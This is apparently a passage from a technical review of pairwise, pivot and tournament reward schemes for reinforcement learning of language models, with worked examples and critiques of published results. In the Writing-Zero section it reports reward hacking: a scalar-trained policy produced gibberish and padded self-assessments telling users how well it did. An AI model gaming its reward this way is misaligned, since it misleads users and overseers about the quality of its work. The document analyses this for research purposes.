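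In the surviving groups, the four best responses get +1 and the four worst get −1, so the policy learns nothing from them about what makes the best response better than the fourth best.

The filter removes far fewer groups when the judge is unreliable. With one vote per pair, it discards almost half of the groups in which the verdicts are perfectly consistent. If each response in a pair were equally likely to win, the filter would discard only about 2% of groups, because random verdicts are rarely lopsided enough to trigger it.

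With two votes, by contrast, a response judged by coin tosses wins both only a quarter of the time, so most of the group gets −1 and the filter drops about 46% of such groups. This is an argument for scoring split votes as −1 after all, at least when a filter follows. Jia and colleagues report no runs with other thresholds and say that limited computing resources kept them from exploring the settings fully.

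### Results against a scalar reward model

The pairwise judge is weak by the usual measure, agreement with human preferences. On two Chinese test sets, it picked the preferred text 57.5% of the time for cultural and creative writing and 54.8% for everyday messages and posts, where chance is 50%. The in-house scalar reward model, which scores each text on its own, reached 64.7% and 62.8%, but it was trained on about 200,000 pairs, compared with about 10,000 for the judge. Jia and colleagues also stopped training the judge early. By the later stages, for more than 95% of the training pairs, its answers to a given pair were either all right or all wrong, which left too few useful examples to continue training efficiently.

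Writing-Zero then trained the same two starting models with each kind of reward. It tested them on WritingBench and on an in-house set of 211 user requests. A separate reward model, trained on human judgements of earlier responses, scored the in-house test.

| Model | WritingBench (out of 10) | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base, scalar reward with GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
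| Base, pairwise judge with BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Writing-Zero with two votes | 8.35 | 3.86 |
| In-house fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned, scalar reward with GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Fine-tuned, pairwise judge with BRPO (Writing-R1) | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The two tests give different results about which reward is better. The 8.87 is higher than DeepSeek-R1's 8.55 on the same benchmark, but Jia and colleagues attribute it to reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward instead of getting better at the task. They saw some of that model's responses turn into largely unreadable gibberish during training, and they conclude that the WritingBench scorer can be exploited in a similar way.

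That explanation covers only one of the two comparisons. When training started from the fine-tuned model, the scalar run also beat the pairwise run on WritingBench, by 8.77 to 8.68, and Jia and colleagues report no unreadable text in that comparison. On the in-house test, the pairwise method led by 1.01 points when training started from the base model but by only 0.24 when it started from the fine-tuned one, so most of its apparent advantage comes from the comparison in which the scalar run broke down.

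The lengths of the responses support the account of reward hacking. The base model trained with the scalar reward wrote responses with a mean length of 1,872, compared with 1,292 for Writing-Zero. The self-explanation it added after the piece, telling the user how well it met the request, averaged 417, compared with 58 for Writing-Zero and 125 for the fine-tuned model. If the total lengths include these additions, they account for about 60% of the difference between the scalar-reward model and Writing-Zero.

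Human annotators compared Writing-R1 with two other models on 166 requests. Against the fine-tuned model it started from, they judged it better 47 times, the same 106 times and worse 13 times. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 47 to 13 would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. Against the scalar-trained model, they judged it better 28 times, the same 120 times and worse 18 times. This result leans towards Writing-R1 but could easily be chance, since equally good models would produce a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18, in either direction, about 18% of the time. There are no such human judgments for Writing-Zero, whose lead on the in-house test was much larger.

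Even a clear win wouldn't show that a random pivot is a good opponent, because the experiment changed the judge and the algorithm together. One arm used a scalar reward model with GRPO, and the other used a pairwise judge with BRPO. No run used the pairwise judge with a fixed anchor or a round-robin, and no run combined the scalar scores with a random pivot. The scalar combination would have added almost no computation, because the algorithm would only have to give +1 to each response that scored higher than the pivot, with no further calls to the judge.

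The pairwise judge is more likely than the pivot to have prevented the added self-explanations, by rewarding them less. GRPO also compares each response with the rest of its group, so under either algorithm, a response that adds a self-explanation gains an advantage only if the scorer rewards it. BRPO may have helped by limiting every advantage to 1, which reduces the influence of a single inflated score on the update.

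### Later recipes with random opponents

*Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses the random pivot to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to write stories from a background, a plot outline and character descriptions. Each response earns +1 or −1 against the pivot, which gets 0 in the paper's algorithm, and the rest of the training follows GRPO. On 300 new prompts, annotators preferred this model's stories 66.8% of the time and those of a model trained with an ordinary scalar reward model 20.9% of the time.

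Li and colleagues also trained a version that kept their method but replaced the pairwise judge with the scalar model. Annotators preferred the full version 62.7% of the time. This comparison comes closer to a test of the judge alone. The pairwise judge agreed with professional screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 pairs, compared with 54.1% for the scalar model. Unlike in Writing-Zero, the judge's greater accuracy is enough to explain the better stories. The other ablations varied the group size used in training the judge and the weighting of rewards by the model's confidence, but none changed how the opponent was chosen.

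A team that overlaps with Writing-Zero's kept the pivot but replaced the all-or-nothing reward. In OpenRS, the system that Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, describe, an off-the-shelf judge first lists how a response differs from the pivot. It then writes criteria suited to those differences, gives each a weight $w_k$, and compares the two texts on each criterion with a verdict $v_k$ from −2 to 2. The pairwise part of the reward is the weighted average,

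$$s_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

A response that does much better on a criterion of weight 3 and slightly worse on one of weight 1 gets $(3 \times 2 - 1)/4 = 1.25$. Two responses that both beat the pivot can now get different rewards, which recovers some of the resolution lost in BRPO. A second part of the reward covers requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit.

The reason for keeping a single pivot is that comparisons take a lot of compute. In a run with a 235-billion-parameter policy and a judge of the same size on 128 GPUs, scoring took 45% of each training step, more than generating the responses did. For groups of 16, a round-robin would require eight times as many comparisons.

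Taking the opponent from the same policy also had a drawback in that run. The judge reads each pair in both orders and records "Same" if its preference reverses. This happened for about 30% of pairs early in training, and the rate rose to about 45% by step 70 of 149 and stayed there. On six test sets, whose pairs usually come from different models, the same judge's rate was between 6% and 21%. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to the similarity of responses from a single policy, and they consider the rate acceptable because a filter removes groups with too many such pairs. Writing-Zero's rule gives −1 for anything short of a win, so a rate of 45% would give an average advantage of −0.45. In a typical group, only about four of the 15 responses would beat the pivot, which is right at the filter's lower limit.

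OpenRS also provides a cleaner comparison of reward types than Writing-Zero does. The starting policy and training data stayed the same, and only the reward changed:

| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | JudgeMark-v2 | EQ-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 68.4 | 43.8 | 82.2 |
| OpenRS, one text at a time | 69.4 | 49.4 | 81.6 |
| OpenRS, against the pivot | 71.3 | 54.4 | 81.2 |

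Comparing each response with the pivot added 1.9 points over scoring texts separately with the same principles. But more than 70% of the total gain over the scalar model came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing. The score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell slightly. None of the five benchmarks directly measures the quality of long pieces of writing. The paper includes no run that chose the opponent differently.

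*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares each response with a separately drawn random opponent from the rest of its group. A win earns 2 and a loss −2. With a consistent judge, the best response always wins and the worst always loses, so every group provides a signal and none has to be discarded because of an extreme pivot. But the responses are no longer all compared with the same opponent. In the paper's groups of six, the third-best response loses if it draws one of the two above it, and the fourth-best wins if it draws one of the two below it. Both happen in the same group 16% of the time, and the update then favours the worse of the two responses. With a shared pivot and a consistent judge, a worse response can never earn more than a better one.

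Wei and colleagues also subtract penalties of up to 5 for unsuitable length and for planning when the task calls for direct writing, or the reverse, and then apply GRPO's normalisation. In a group of six, the factor of $G/(G-1)$ that Gao and colleagues derived makes the reward for winning count 20% more relative to the penalties than the formula suggests, but the penalties are so large that this probably changes little. The training raised an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's WritingBench score from 77.11 to 82.42 out of 100. Wei and colleagues didn't compare separate opponents with a shared pivot, so it is unclear how much of that gain depended on the choice.

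## ArenaRL and knockout tournaments among agent outputs

Comparing a response with one random opponent gives only a noisy estimate of how often it would beat the rest of its group. In Pref-GRPO, Wang and colleagues measured the full win rate by having a judge compare every pair of the eight images that the generator FLUX.1-dev produced for each prompt. On a 600-prompt test of how closely images follow their prompts, the generator scored 69.46 after training on win rates, compared with 61.30 before training and 63.62 after training on pointwise scores.

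The lead over pointwise scoring could come from either the win rates or the pairwise judge. To separate them, Wang and colleagues trained another generator on win rates computed from the pointwise scores, counting the higher-scoring image in each pair as the winner. This generator scored 64.32, so win rates alone account for only 0.70 of the 5.84-point lead, and the pairwise judge accounts for the other 5.14. Win rates improved stability more than they improved the score, since even those computed from pointwise scores greatly reduced the drift towards dark images. The method also tolerated errors by the judge. When they reversed a random tenth of the verdicts, the score fell only to 67.92.

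The main drawback of pairwise judging is the extra computation. With four groups of 16 in each training step, it took 480 requests and 22 seconds, compared with 64 requests and 5 seconds for pointwise scoring. Wang and colleagues call this overhead moderate, and for images it probably is. But an agent that plans a trip or researches a report produces a much longer output, called a trajectory, which includes its reasoning, its calls to search engines and other tools, the results and its final answer. Zhang and colleagues thought a round-robin would take too much computation for trajectories, so they designed ArenaRL to produce a similar ranking from fewer comparisons.

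### Five ways to rank a group

ArenaRL's judge reads the user's request and two trajectories and scores each trajectory. It reads each pair in both orders, and the trajectory with the higher total score wins. Zhang and colleagues tested five ways of choosing which trajectories to compare.

The round-robin scheme ranks trajectories by win rate. The pivot scheme compares each sampled trajectory only with the pivot, which the policy generates by always choosing the most probable next token. It then ranks the trajectories by their scores in these comparisons, using the pivot's average score across all of these comparisons as its own.

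Seeded single elimination adds a knockout tournament to the pivot scheme. Comparisons with the pivot give each trajectory a provisional rank, or seed. Strong seeds then meet weak ones, and a trajectory goes out after one loss. Without seeding, the two best trajectories could meet in the first round, and one of them would go out as early as the worst. In double elimination, a trajectory goes out only after two losses. Zhang and colleagues started it from a random draw to keep its compute level with that of the seeded knockout.

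The Swiss system, which comes from chess, eliminates no trajectories. Each round pairs trajectories with the same win-loss record, and a group of $N$ takes about $\log_2 N$ rounds. Trajectories are ranked by total wins, and ties go to the one whose opponents won more often, as measured by the Buchholz score.

Each scheme ends with a complete ranking, from rank 0 for the best trajectory to rank $N-1$ for the worst. The reward is

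$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N-1},$$

and GRPO's usual normalisation turns the rewards into advantages.

### A seeded bracket of eight

Suppose the judge's scores run from 0 to 10, and the seeding comparisons give eight trajectories 8.2, 7.9, 7.5, 7.2, 7.0, 6.6, 6.1 and 5.4. These become seeds 1 to 8. The pivot, with its average of 7.2, is seed 4. ArenaRL's algorithm then arranges the first round so that seeds 1 and 2 can meet only in the final:

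| Round | Match | Scores | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | Seed 1 v seed 8 | 8.0 – 5.5 | Seed 1 |
| Quarter-final | Seed 3 v seed 6 | 6.8 – 7.4 | Seed 6 |
| Quarter-final | Seed 4 v seed 5 | 7.3 – 6.9 | Seed 4 |
| Quarter-final | Seed 2 v seed 7 | 8.1 – 6.3 | Seed 2 |
| Semi-final | Seed 1 v seed 6 | 7.8 – 7.0 | Seed 1 |
| Semi-final | Seed 4 v seed 2 | 7.1 – 7.9 | Seed 2 |
| Final | Seed 1 v seed 2 | 7.6 – 8.0 | Seed 2 |

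The algorithm ranks trajectories first by how far they got in the tournament, then by the sum of all their scores, including the seeding score. Of the two losing semi-finalists, seed 4 has 7.2 + 7.3 + 7.1 = 21.6 and seed 6 has 6.6 + 7.4 + 7.0 = 21.0, so seed 4 ranks higher. The four quarter-final losers have totals of 14.3, 13.9, 12.4 and 10.9.

| Rank | Trajectory | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
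| 0 | Seed 2 | 1.00 | +1.53 |
| 1 | Seed 1 | 0.86 | +1.09 |
| 2 | Seed 4 | 0.71 | +0.65 |
| 3 | Seed 6 | 0.57 | +0.22 |
| 4 | Seed 3 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| 5 | Seed 5 | 0.29 | −0.65 |
| 6 | Seed 7 | 0.14 | −1.09 |
| 7 | Seed 8 | 0.00 | −1.53 |

The procedure takes 14 comparisons, seven for the seeding and seven for the knockout. The third seed lost one match by 0.6 and ended up with a negative advantage, so the update discourages that output. Repeating the tournament, as *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) does, reduces the effect of a single unlucky loss.

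Because the rewards depend only on ranks, every group of eight gets these same eight advantages, so a group can never saturate. The drawback, as with win rates, is that eight equally good trajectories produce as large an update as eight very different ones.

### Reward resolution and judge calls

Eight responses form 28 pairs, and a reward separates a pair if it gives the two responses different values. If each response is compared with the same outside opponent and can only win or lose, $k$ responses win and $8-k$ lose, so the reward separates $k(8-k)$ pairs. That is at most 16 pairs, when four win and four lose.

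A plain knockout among eight trajectories, scored by wins, produces one trajectory with three wins, one with two, two with one and four with none. Six pairs of first-round losers and the one pair of losing semi-finalists are tied, so the knockout separates 21 of the 28 pairs. A round-robin separates all 28 if the judge's verdicts never form a cycle.

| Scheme | Comparisons, group of 8 | Comparisons, group of 16 | Pairs separated by wins alone, group of 8 |
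|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed anchor | 8 | 16 | Up to 16 |
| Pivot | 7 | 15 | Up to 19 |
| Unseeded knockout | 7 | 15 | 21 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 32 | 22 |
| Double elimination | 14 | 30 | 26 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 30 | 21 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 120 | Up to 28 |

The pivot can do slightly better than a fixed anchor because it belongs to the group and can be placed between the winners and the losers. (In Writing-Zero it gets the same reward as the losers, which brings the maximum back to 16.) Zhang and colleagues list the Swiss system's complexity as $N \log N$, which describes how the number of matches grows. Each round has only $N/2$ matches, so the actual count is half as large. Double elimination needs one extra match if the finalist with one loss beats the unbeaten one.

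A tournament can separate two responses and still put them in the wrong order. Suppose the judge is perfect and the draw for a plain knockout of eight is random. The second-best response then has a three-in-seven chance of landing in the same half as the best and missing the final. On average, about 2.3 of the 21 separated pairs are in the wrong order. Correct seeding would reduce that to zero. The Swiss system has a milder version of the problem. Csató and Sziklai note in *The efficacy-competitiveness frontier in the Swiss system* (2026) that with eight players, three rounds and a perfect judge, only first and last place are certain to be right.

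These limits apply to rewards that record only wins. ArenaRL also uses the judge's scores, so even its pivot scheme can give eight trajectories eight different rewards. But these finer distinctions are only as reliable as the scores, which come from comparisons with different opponents. In the bracket above, seed 8 scored 5.5 against the top seed, and a judge might well have scored it higher against a weaker trajectory.

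A later paper from an overlapping team measured the cost in practice. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaFlow*, counted judge calls for eight groups of 16 on travel planning:

| Method | Judge calls | Tokens (millions) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise GRPO | 128 | 0.29 | 57 min |
| Pref-GRPO (round-robin) | 960 | 3.87 | 2 h 2 min |
| ArenaRL (seeded knockout) | 240 | 1.52 | 1 h 16 min |

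The call counts match one call per comparison, so they leave out the second reading of each pair. The token figures understate the saving because the Pref-GRPO judge in this test read only final answers and used about 4,000 tokens per comparison, while ArenaRL's judge read trajectories and used about 6,300. At ArenaRL's rate, a round-robin would use about 6.1 million tokens.

A knockout involves more waiting than a round-robin. The seeding can't finish until the slowest trajectory does, and each round has to wait for the one before. A group of 16 needs five stages in sequence (the seeding and four rounds), whereas a round-robin can make all its comparisons at once if there are enough processors.

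In *Reasoning Arena*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) train models on mathematics and code, using a judge only for groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong. Judging begins before the whole group is finished. As soon as a response is complete, the judge compares it with the best, median and worst of those already finished, which takes about 42 comparisons for a group of 16. Raw win rates would be misleading because some responses face harder opponents than others, so the method fits the Bradley-Terry model to the results and uses the estimated qualities, rescaled from 0 to 1, as rewards. Zhou and colleagues found that this worked about as well as a full round-robin.

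### How the five schemes did on travel planning

Zhang and colleagues trained one policy with each scheme, using groups of eight. Each policy started from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, already trained to imitate example trajectories. The test, Open-Travel, has 50 requests for each of five kinds of task, such as finding places near a given point or planning a day trip. Two judge models compare each output with a fixed one from a strong commercial model, and a policy's score is the share of decided comparisons it wins.

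| Scheme | Mean of five tasks | Search task | Mean of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.4 | 29.7 | 13.1 |
| Pivot | 27.8 | 41.3 | 24.4 |
| Swiss system | 28.3 | 43.0 | 24.6 |
| Double elimination | 30.2 | 52.4 | 24.6 |
| Seeded single elimination | 32.5 | 69.9 | 23.2 |
| Round-robin | 32.9 | 66.3 | 24.5 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that seeded single elimination offers the best balance, nearly matching the round-robin with half the comparisons. That is a fair reading of the overall means, but the differences come almost entirely from the search task. On the other four tasks, every scheme scores between 23.2 and 24.6, and seeded single elimination scores lowest.

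The 28.6-point gap in search scores between the pivot and the seeded knockout may be real, since it is too large to be explained by the choice of 50 test requests. It could still come from chance variation in training, because each scheme had only one run and search scores seem to vary a lot between runs. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model with the seeded knockout and no imitation stage, its search score peaked at 71% after 160 steps. A similar run for the ArenaFlow paper stopped after 120 steps and reached 47.0%.

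The evidence is also indirect. Zhang and colleagues say the knockout's advantage estimates are nearly as accurate as a round-robin's, but the table reports results for trained policies rather than rankings. Ranking the same groups with both schemes and counting the pairs they order differently would test the claim more directly, without any training.

Research on sports tournaments gives some reason to doubt the ranking of the schemes. Sziklai, Biró and Csató (2021), in *The efficacy of tournament designs*, simulated contests between 32 players of known strength. For a given number of matches, the Swiss system generally recovered the true order best, especially over the whole field. Seeding a knockout helped only marginally unless the organisers already knew unrealistically well who was strongest. *An Analysis of Tournament Structure* (2016) recommends single elimination for finding a single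 winner, but in GRPO the whole order matters because every response gets an advantage.

ArenaRL's knockout has an advantage that the simulated knockouts lacked. Its seeds come from new comparisons of the trajectories instead of past performance, and the scores from those comparisons also help decide the final ranking. ArenaRL's Swiss version used no such scores and made two fewer comparisons. It is hard to tell from one training run per scheme whether these differences are enough to reverse the result from sport.

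Group size had a clearer effect. With the seeded knockout, the mean score was 20.8 for groups of two, 32.5 for groups of eight and 41.8 for groups of 16. Between eight and 16, the search score fell slightly, but scores on the other four tasks all improved, and their mean rose from 23.2 to 35.7. A knockout among 16 takes 30 comparisons, almost the same number as a round-robin among eight, which scored 32.9. This is a better argument for the knockout than the comparison of schemes, because a developer can use a larger group with almost the same amount of judging, although the policy must generate twice as many trajectories.

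### Results against pointwise rewards

The main experiments used the seeded knockout, with groups of 16 for travel planning and writing and groups of eight for research reports.

| Test | Before RL | Pointwise GRPO | ArenaRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Travel, win rate | 16.4% | 16.4% | 41.8% |
| Open-DeepResearch, win rate among valid outputs | 16.7% | 25.2% | 64.3% |
| Open-DeepResearch, valid outputs | 32% | 17% | 99% |
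| Writing, average score on three benchmarks | 72.17 | 73.60 | 80.30 |

An output in the research test is invalid if the agent fills its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, before answering. The test has only 100 requests, and pointwise GRPO's 25.2% win rate is based on its 17 valid reports. If invalid outputs counted as losses, the win rate would be about 4% for pointwise GRPO and about 64% for ArenaRL.

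These gains are large, but some of the improvement over GRPO could come from showing the judge more of the agent's work rather than from the change in reward. The pointwise judge used with GRPO read only the final answer, whereas ArenaRL's judge also read the reasoning and tool calls. Running GRPO with a pointwise judge that also read the reasoning and tool calls would have tested this.

The ArenaFlow paper fills part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues trained some agents with Writing-Zero's random pivot and others with Pref-GRPO's round-robin, using the same starting model and judge for both. In both cases, the judge compared only final answers.

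| Reward | Judge reads | Open-Travel | Open-DeepResearch | Valid research outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise GRPO | Answer | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17% |
| Random pivot | Answers | 25.8 | 40.1 | 88% |
| Round-robin | Answers | 32.2 | 47.3 | 96% |
| Seeded knockout, from the ArenaRL paper | Trajectories | 41.8 | 64.3 | 99% |

Comparing answers was enough to recover most of the valid outputs. If the numbers from the two papers are comparable, this also accounts for more than half of ArenaRL's lead over pointwise GRPO on both tests. The rest could come from reading the trajectories, from the knockout tournament, or from both.

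The same table has the most direct evidence so far on comparing responses with a single pivot versus a whole group. With the same judge and the same kind of text, the round-robin beat the random pivot by 6.4 points on travel and 7.2 on research, but used eight times as many comparisons. Writing-Zero's method also differs in its all-or-nothing advantages and its filter for lopsided groups, so the choice of opponent may not explain the whole gap.

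Another concern is that Qwen3-Max is both the training judge and one of the two test judges, so a policy could score higher by learning its particular preferences. This also applies to pointwise GRPO, and two later results make the explanation less likely. On DeepResearch Bench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro grades reports against a reference, ArenaRL scored 37.6, Pref-GRPO 34.1 and pointwise GRPO 28.6. ArenaFlow also trained its own method with GPT-5 as the judge, and the travel score was 56.8, slightly above the 55.4 with Qwen3-Max.

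None of these experiments tests a fixed anchor. ArenaRL's "quality anchor" comes from the current policy, so it improves as the policy does. Zhang and colleagues had suitable outside texts, since they measured every win rate against fixed outputs from commercial models, but they didn't use such texts as training opponents. Tongyi Lab, the Alibaba laboratory behind ArenaRL, has released code for all five schemes, so the missing comparison should be fairly easy to run.

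The run without an imitation stage suggests one situation in which a strong fixed anchor would fail. At the start, that model won none of its comparisons with the commercial outputs on the search task. If it had trained against opponents that strong, practically every response would have lost. The knockout could still identify the least bad trajectory in each group. A weaker anchor, or a ladder like the one in Writing-RL, might also have avoided the problem.

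### ArenaFlow and credit for single steps

ArenaRL gives every step of a trajectory the same advantage, so a pointless search in a winning trajectory gets as much reinforcement as the decision that won the comparison. ArenaFlow keeps the seeded knockout but asks the judge for more than a winner. After each match, the judge also lists the steps that contributed most to the win. The advantage of step $k$ in trajectory $i$ becomes

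$$A_i^k = A_i + \max(A_i, 0)\, g_i^k,$$

where $g_i^k$ runs from 0 for a step that the judge never listed to 1 for the trajectory's most important step. Steps from later rounds count for more, because the opponents there have already won matches. In the bracket above, the champion's most important step would get an advantage of about 3.06, and a step that the judge never listed would keep 1.53. Trajectories with negative advantages stay as they were.

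The judge also records useful strategies, called "skills", such as checking a ticket price before adding it to a budget. A language model merges the skills from the champion's matches into a single entry in a shared memory. When a new request arrives, the system adds the three most suitable skills to the policy's prompt. After each tournament, a skill gains credit if the judge finds that it contributed to the winning steps, and the system stops using it if its average credit is negative after five trials. This pruning kept the memory to about 248 skills after 100 training steps, compared with 800 without it.

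Three human annotators checked the judge's lists of important steps on 200 comparisons. The annotators had also marked about 82% of the steps the judge listed, and the judge found about 77% of the steps they marked. For eight groups of 16, the extra output raises the number of judge calls from 240 to 248 and the number of tokens from 1.52 million to 1.97 million.

ArenaFlow scored 55.4 on Open-Travel and 69.1 on Open-DeepResearch, compared with 35.9 and 54.7 for ArenaRL in the same paper. Neither method had an imitation stage in that comparison. ArenaFlow's lead is smaller against the original ArenaRL results, which came from training with an imitation stage: 13.6 points on Open-Travel and 4.8 on Open-DeepResearch.

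On travel planning, removing the step-level credit lowered ArenaFlow's score from 55.4 to 48.6, and removing the skill memory instead lowered it to 41.2. The memory therefore contributed about twice as much as the step-level credit. The memory gives advice to the policy before it acts, so a developer could combine it with any of the reward schemes, including a fixed anchor.

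## Tournament-GRPO and repeated tournaments for research reports

ArenaRL runs one seeded knockout tournament per group and breaks ties with the judge's scores. *Tournament-GRPO* instead runs several knockouts among the same reports, each with a new random draw, and adds up each report's wins. It uses neither seeding nor the judge's scores.

The idea comes from work on search engines. In *TourRank*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) had a language model rank 100 documents by their relevance to a query. The model picked the most relevant documents from each small batch, and documents earned a point for each stage they passed. One tournament leaves many documents tied, so they ran several and added up the points. On one standard test set, the quality of the top ten results rose from 66.2 out of 100 after one tournament to 69.5 after two and 71.6 after ten.

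### From wins to rewards

In Tournament-GRPO, the policy writes eight reports for each prompt. Each tournament then runs as follows:

1. The algorithm shuffles the reports still in the competition and splits them into heats of two or four.
2. The judge reads the prompt, a rubric and the reports in each heat. It names one winner from a heat of two, or two winners from a heat of four.
3. Each winner earns a point and goes through to the next round. The losers drop out.
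4. The rounds continue until one report is left (with heats of two) or two are left (with heats of four).

A tournament takes seven judge calls with heats of two and three calls with heats of four. The algorithm repeats it $M$ times, with all eight reports back in each time. If $s_i$ is report $i$'s total points, and $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest totals in the group, its reward is

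$$r_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}} + f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is 1 if the report follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then computes the advantages as usual.

Suppose reports A to H run from best to worst, all in the right format, and the judge always picks the better one. In the first of three tournaments with heats of two, B has the bad luck to meet A in the opening round:

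| Report | Points in each tournament | Total | Advantage after one | Advantage after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 3, 3 | 9 | +2.02 | +2.29 |
| B | 0, 2, 2 | 4 | −0.83 | +0.49 |
| C | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | +0.12 | +0.13 |
| D | 2, 1, 0 | 3 | +1.07 | +0.13 |
| E | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | +0.12 | −0.58 |
| F | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | −0.83 | −0.58 |
| G | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| H | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.83 | −0.94 |

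With one tournament, the update would discourage B, the second-best report, as strongly as the worst. This happens in one draw out of seven. Two more tournaments are enough here to put B back in second place.

Repeating the tournament averages out the effects of random matchups and presentation order, but a mistake that the judge makes every time stays in the reward. The judge runs at temperature zero, meaning it always picks its most probable answer, so it will usually give the same verdict when it compares the same two reports again in the same order.

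More repeats don't bring the rewards closer to those of a round-robin, either. With a perfect judge and a very large number of tournaments, the advantages would settle at these values:

| Report | Round-robin | Heats of two | Heats of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.53 | +2.32 | +1.62 |
| B | +1.09 | +0.61 | +1.62 |
| C | +0.65 | +0.14 | +0.14 |
| D | +0.22 | −0.21 | −0.16 |
| E | −0.22 | −0.46 | −0.49 |
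| F | −0.65 | −0.64 | −0.78 |
| G | −1.09 | −0.80 | −0.97 |
| H | −1.53 | −0.96 | −0.97 |

Heats of two put most of the reinforcement on the best report. With heats of four, A and B always advance together, so repeating the tournament can't separate them. Some of the difference in results between these schemes may therefore come from how they spread the reinforcement rather than how accurately they rank the reports.

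The rescaling gives the top report 1 and the bottom report 0, however close their scores are. Eight tournaments with heats of two award 56 points, an average of seven per report. If one report had 8 points, another had 6 and the rest had 7, their advantages would be +2, −2 and 0, although one win above or below the average could easily be chance. GRPO would produce the same advantages without the rescaling, because it divides by the standard deviation. But the rescaling does change the penalty for a format error, which always equals the gap between the best and worst reports.

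*Tournament-GRPO* prints the rewards of two reports from one training group. The prompt asked for the methodology of a study on poor sanitation in South African low-cost housing, and the group went through two tournaments with heats of two. The top report had 3 out of a possible 6 points, which rescaling turned into the full reward of 1. A champion earns 3 points in a single tournament, so if no report had more than 3 in total, the two tournaments had different champions, and each champion lost its first match in the other tournament. A judge with consistent preferences would have picked the same champion twice. The report with no points has a section headed "Queenship and Reliability", which makes no sense in a methodology, so the judge seems to have been right to place that report at the bottom.

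### Why the reward curve doesn't show progress

The points in a group always add up to the same total, as do the win rates that Gao and colleagues analysed. So with a single tournament and heats of two, the average reward before the format bonus is 0.29 at every step, whether the reports are good or bad.

With more tournaments, the average reward can change, but misleadingly. It is 0.29 when the same reports win every time and 0.5 in the near-tie described above, so a rising curve could mean that the reports have become harder for the judge to tell apart. The format bonus also raises the average as the policy learns the format. Tournament-GRPO therefore uses the training rewards only to check that the calculation is working, and uses a separate benchmark to measure progress and compare settings.

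### Scores on DeepResearch Bench

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which could search the web and open pages before writing its report. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct was the judge. Before training, GPT-4o wrote a rubric of five to seven items for each prompt.

The benchmark has 100 research tasks that specialists in 22 fields wrote. Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, found that a judge tends to give uniformly high marks to reports it reads alone. Their judge therefore reads each report next to a fixed reference, which Google's Gemini Deep Research wrote, and marks both. If the marks are $m$ and $m_{\text{ref}}$, the report scores

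$$100 \times \frac{m}{m + m_{\text{ref}}},$$

so 50 means that it is as good as the reference. The policy thus trains by comparison with its own reports and takes its test against a fixed anchor.

In the table below, "reports read" counts a report once for every judge call that includes it.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Reports read | Score after epoch 1 | Score after epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
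| No reinforcement learning | – | – | 32.13 | – |
| GRPO, one overall score | 8 | 8 | 38.60 | 32.14 |
| GRPO, one score per rubric item | 40–56 | 40–56 | 42.79 | 41.20 |
| GDPO, one score per rubric item | 40–56 | 40–56 | 40.61 | 50.71 |
| Round-robin | 28 | 56 | 46.25 | 50.57 |
| Heats of two, M = 1 | 7 | 14 | 42.40 | 50.20 |
| Heats of two, M = 2 | 14 | 28 | 51.01 | 52.96 |
| Heats of two, M = 3 | 21 | 42 | 52.28 | 47.81 |
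| Heats of two, M = 4 | 28 | 56 | 46.33 | 55.04 |
| Heats of two, M = 8 | 56 | 112 | 46.98 | 53.84 |
| Heats of four, M = 1 | 3 | 12 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| Heats of four, M = 2 | 6 | 24 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| Heats of four, M = 3 | 9 | 36 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| Heats of four, M = 4 | 12 | 48 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| Heats of four, M = 8 | 24 | 96 | 41.17 | 55.09 |

These scores aren't comparable with those of commercial systems because the judges were different. Du and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and OpenAI's Deep Research scored 46.98. The Tournament-GRPO evaluation used the same judge as its training, so a score of 55 doesn't show that a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed OpenAI's system.

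The first epoch took 88.6 hours with the round-robin. With heats of two, it took 59.7, 62.9, 67.8 and 73.1 hours for one to four tournaments. The pointwise runs averaged 11.5 hours. A single tournament took five times as long as that, even though it needs one judge call fewer than the simplest pointwise method, so the number of calls doesn't explain the gap. Each extra tournament added about 4.5 hours on average, which leaves roughly 55 hours that didn't depend on the number of tournaments. Longer reports or a slower set-up for the judge might explain those 55 hours.

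### Best of ten settings against one round-robin

*Tournament-GRPO* reports a gain of 4.52 points over the strongest competing method, based on scores of 55.09 for eight tournaments with heats of four and 50.57 for the round-robin. But the strongest competitor after two epochs was GDPO, at 50.71, which makes the gain 4.38.

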